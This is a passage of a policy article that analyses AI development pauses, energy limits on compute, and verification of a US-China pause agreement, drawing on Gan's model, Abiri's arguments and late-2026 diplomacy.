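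In the model, the follower's compute doubles every six months, while China's stock grows much more slowly because of its chip shortage. A freeze in the United States would therefore do less harm than the last row suggests. The model also makes safety research depend on the share of compute it gets, not the amount, so safety research doesn't suffer when the total shrinks. That makes the limit look better than it probably would be.

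A laboratory could also protect its capability research, which uses only half of its compute, by serving fewer customers. If it stopped serving them entirely and gave safety research 5% of the remaining compute, it could lose 47% of its total without cutting capability research. Few companies could afford to give up all their revenue, but even a partial shift of compute from customers to capability research would reduce the delay. A laboratory under pressure might take compute from safety research first.

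The effect of relocation depends on who gets the compute. If American laboratories rebuild all the lost capacity in Canada and use it themselves, the first row of the table applies again, apart from any delay and the greater risk of theft at some foreign sites. If the displaced chips reach Chinese developers, the follower's own research speeds up. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

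Restricting the follower has the opposite effect. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a simplified version of export controls, raises its catch-up time to 13.3 months. Halving how fast it learns from the leader, for example through better laboratory security, raises its catch-up time to 14.9 months. The leader could then pause for longer, and the risk after its longest possible pause would fall from 29% to 18%. A country that wants to slow down alone would gain more from protecting its research than from export controls as modelled, although Gan does not estimate the cost of either.

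### Rules that act on compute

Compute is easier to regulate than ideas. Gan's companion paper cites earlier research for the claim that outsiders can detect and monitor large amounts of compute and can tell training from inference. The paper studies rules such as minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. A regulator enforcing these rules has to know how the chips are being used, which requires access to a laboratory's records. A cap on hazard requires outside assessors to estimate the danger.

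An energy limit takes less information to enforce, because grid operators already meter electricity and satellites can detect new buildings. But it doesn't distinguish between uses of electricity, so a megawatt that a hospital uses to read scans counts the same as one that trains a frontier model. It also doesn't make laboratories spend more on safety.

Rules that fix the shares of compute determine roughly when each milestone arrives but leave the danger uncertain, whereas a cap on hazard limits the danger but leaves the timing uncertain. An energy limit leaves both uncertain, because the delay depends on how laboratories divide their remaining compute and the danger depends on safety research, which the limit does not encourage. A government could combine an energy limit with a minimum share of compute for safety. In the model, raising that share to 25% by taking compute from customers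 lowers the total risk from 80% to 57% even without a slowdown, so a government could get much of the benefit without limiting power.

### Does speed bring security?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes the assumption behind the case against slowing down, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." It holds that a country should give up safety rules because every month of extra speed does more for its security than the rules do. Abiri argues that the three premises it depends on are all false.

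Abiri disputes the premise that speed produces a lasting lead, arguing that AI capabilities spread quickly and citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by weakening its rules to extend it. But the same evidence counts against a unilateral pause, because a rival that catches up so quickly leaves little time for one. The figures also come from a period when the Americans were racing, so they don't show how fast a follower would advance with no leader to learn from, though in Gan's model the follower would slow down.

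Another premise is that safety rules greatly slow innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors and that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, where reviews found generally small effects on competitiveness. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also deny that safer development has to be slower. They recommend that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while they build up their ability to regulate.

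This reply works for testing requirements and liability rules but not for energy limits. A laboratory can test its model before release and still train the next one on time, but it can't train a model on chips that have no power. Supporters of a moratorium generally want the delay, so they can't also argue that a moratorium wouldn't slow AI development.

Abiri disputes the third premise, that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation, which he thinks only regulation can contain. In the medium term, AI could help small groups make biological weapons if governments do not screen DNA orders and evaluate models. In the long term, countries racing to build AI that surpasses people may deploy systems they cannot control. In each case, the dangerous capability spreads to rivals and criminals, so the country that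 developed it first is exposed too.

Of the three arguments, this one most supports slowing down, and Gan's results are partly consistent with it, since even the leader faces an 80% risk in a race at full speed. But Abiri is defending safeguards, and an energy limit does not include any, such as screening DNA orders or testing models before release. At most it gives a government more time to introduce such measures, and Congress could introduce them without restricting electricity.

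### Chips and algorithms that build up

Another objection to pauses is that AI advances faster after they end, because chips accumulate and researchers find better algorithms in the meantime. That leaves less time to study each new model.

In Gan's model, compute quadruples during a one-year pause in capability research. If the leader then puts the usual 50% of its compute into capability research, progress is twice as fast as it would have been at the start of the pause. The remaining work takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays the last milestone by only about five months.

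Gan sees the build-up as an opportunity. A laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. It is doubtful that a laboratory would do this after losing a year of sales, especially with a rival close behind. A government could require this use of compute, but an energy limit alone would not.

The objection applies differently to an energy limit, because chips without power add no compute. Suppose the leader's compute stops growing for a year while research continues. By the same equations, the last milestone comes about seven months late if compute then resumes its old growth rate from the level where it stopped. If companies install all the compute they missed as soon as the limit ends, the delay is less than two months. Seven months is probably closer if the limit halts construction, because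 companies would still have to build the sites. The shorter delay would be closer if finished buildings were only waiting for a grid connection.

Algorithms can keep improving during an energy limit. If they became three times as efficient each year, the chips installed before a two-year halt would do nine times as much work by the end of it. Progress would probably be slower than that, because researchers would be short of chips for experiments. Chinese laboratories would also learn of some of the improvements through published research.

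### What a verified agreement would change

If both countries stop capability research and continue with safety, the lead stays the same and the pause can last longer than a year, whereas a leader pausing alone would lose its lead after 12 months. A joint 12-month pause reduces the risk to 27%, little better than the 29% when only the leader pauses, but a joint pause of 24 months reduces it to 7% and one of 36 months to 2.3%. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If both countries finish, a joint 24-month pause still leaves a 79% risk.

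The difficulty is that each country gains if it secretly continues while the other stops. Gan gives the outcomes these values for each country:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get by keeping the agreement. Inspections can deter cheating because a country caught in time faces a renewed race, which is worth only 1.0. A 32% chance of detection is enough. Cheating, which is worth 3.2 if undetected, is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 on average, or about 2.5, which is no more than keeping the agreement.

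But inspectors have to find the cheating before the follower catches up, and they have less time to do so as the pause goes on, because compute keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The less time inspectors have, the more intensive inspections need to be. On the paper's scale, inspections cost each country 0.86 at the start and 1.8 after two years, while cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on neither country would pay for enough inspections to deter the other from cheating.

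The limit of 18.9 months depends on assumed values for national interests and inspection costs. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it could not start. If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, the agreement could last until month 25.5. When Gan replaces the assumed risks in these payoffs with the much higher risks used in the rest of the model, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The calculation also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the main example, if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36-month pause, the follower would be ahead for at least two years, but the leader would still finish first.

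A one-sided energy limit could make an agreement harder to reach. The more alike the two countries are in compute, the shorter the window. The compute shares in this table follow from the paper's figures for research speed:

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader | Agreement can last until month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
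| 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | Cannot start |
| 100% | 4.4 | Cannot start |

China is estimated to have about 9% as much compute as the United States at the end of 2026, which is closest to the second row. If an American halt doubled that ratio, an agreement that could have lasted for months might last hardly any time. National totals are only a rough guide to what one laboratory can use, but a government that plans to negotiate a pause still has a reason to keep its lead in compute until then.

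A limit that both countries adopted would help, because the window shrinks only when compute grows. In a version of the model where compute doubles every three months, the agreement ends at month 10.9. A joint limit on new data centres would also be fairly easy to check, because large sites are visible and use a lot of electricity. Energy restrictions therefore fit the safety argument much better as part of an agreement than as a substitute for one.

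The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement of this kind, called Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, so it would last only if inspections were much cheaper or compute were limited.

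### The talks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a pause. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in whether they call the subject "super intelligence" or AI.

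Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said in November that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Exchanging methods would involve far less than the inspections in Gan's model. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the next round was still due that month and nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

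Two days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

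Trump's position on common rules is less clear. Before the meeting, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both want regulations. Both remarks would be compatible with each country setting its own rules, but a verified pause would need an international agreement.

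VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. In Gan's model, too, an agreement is harder to sustain when the follower is close behind.

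The industry's calls for a slower pace have not produced a common plan either. The AI Futures Project proposes several domestic rules, including minimum shares of compute for safety research and a cap on each company's monthly risk. Gan's results suggest that the cap could backfire if China kept racing. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says democratic governments should decide the pace, not "any one lab, company, or special interest group". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to keep control of superintelligence.
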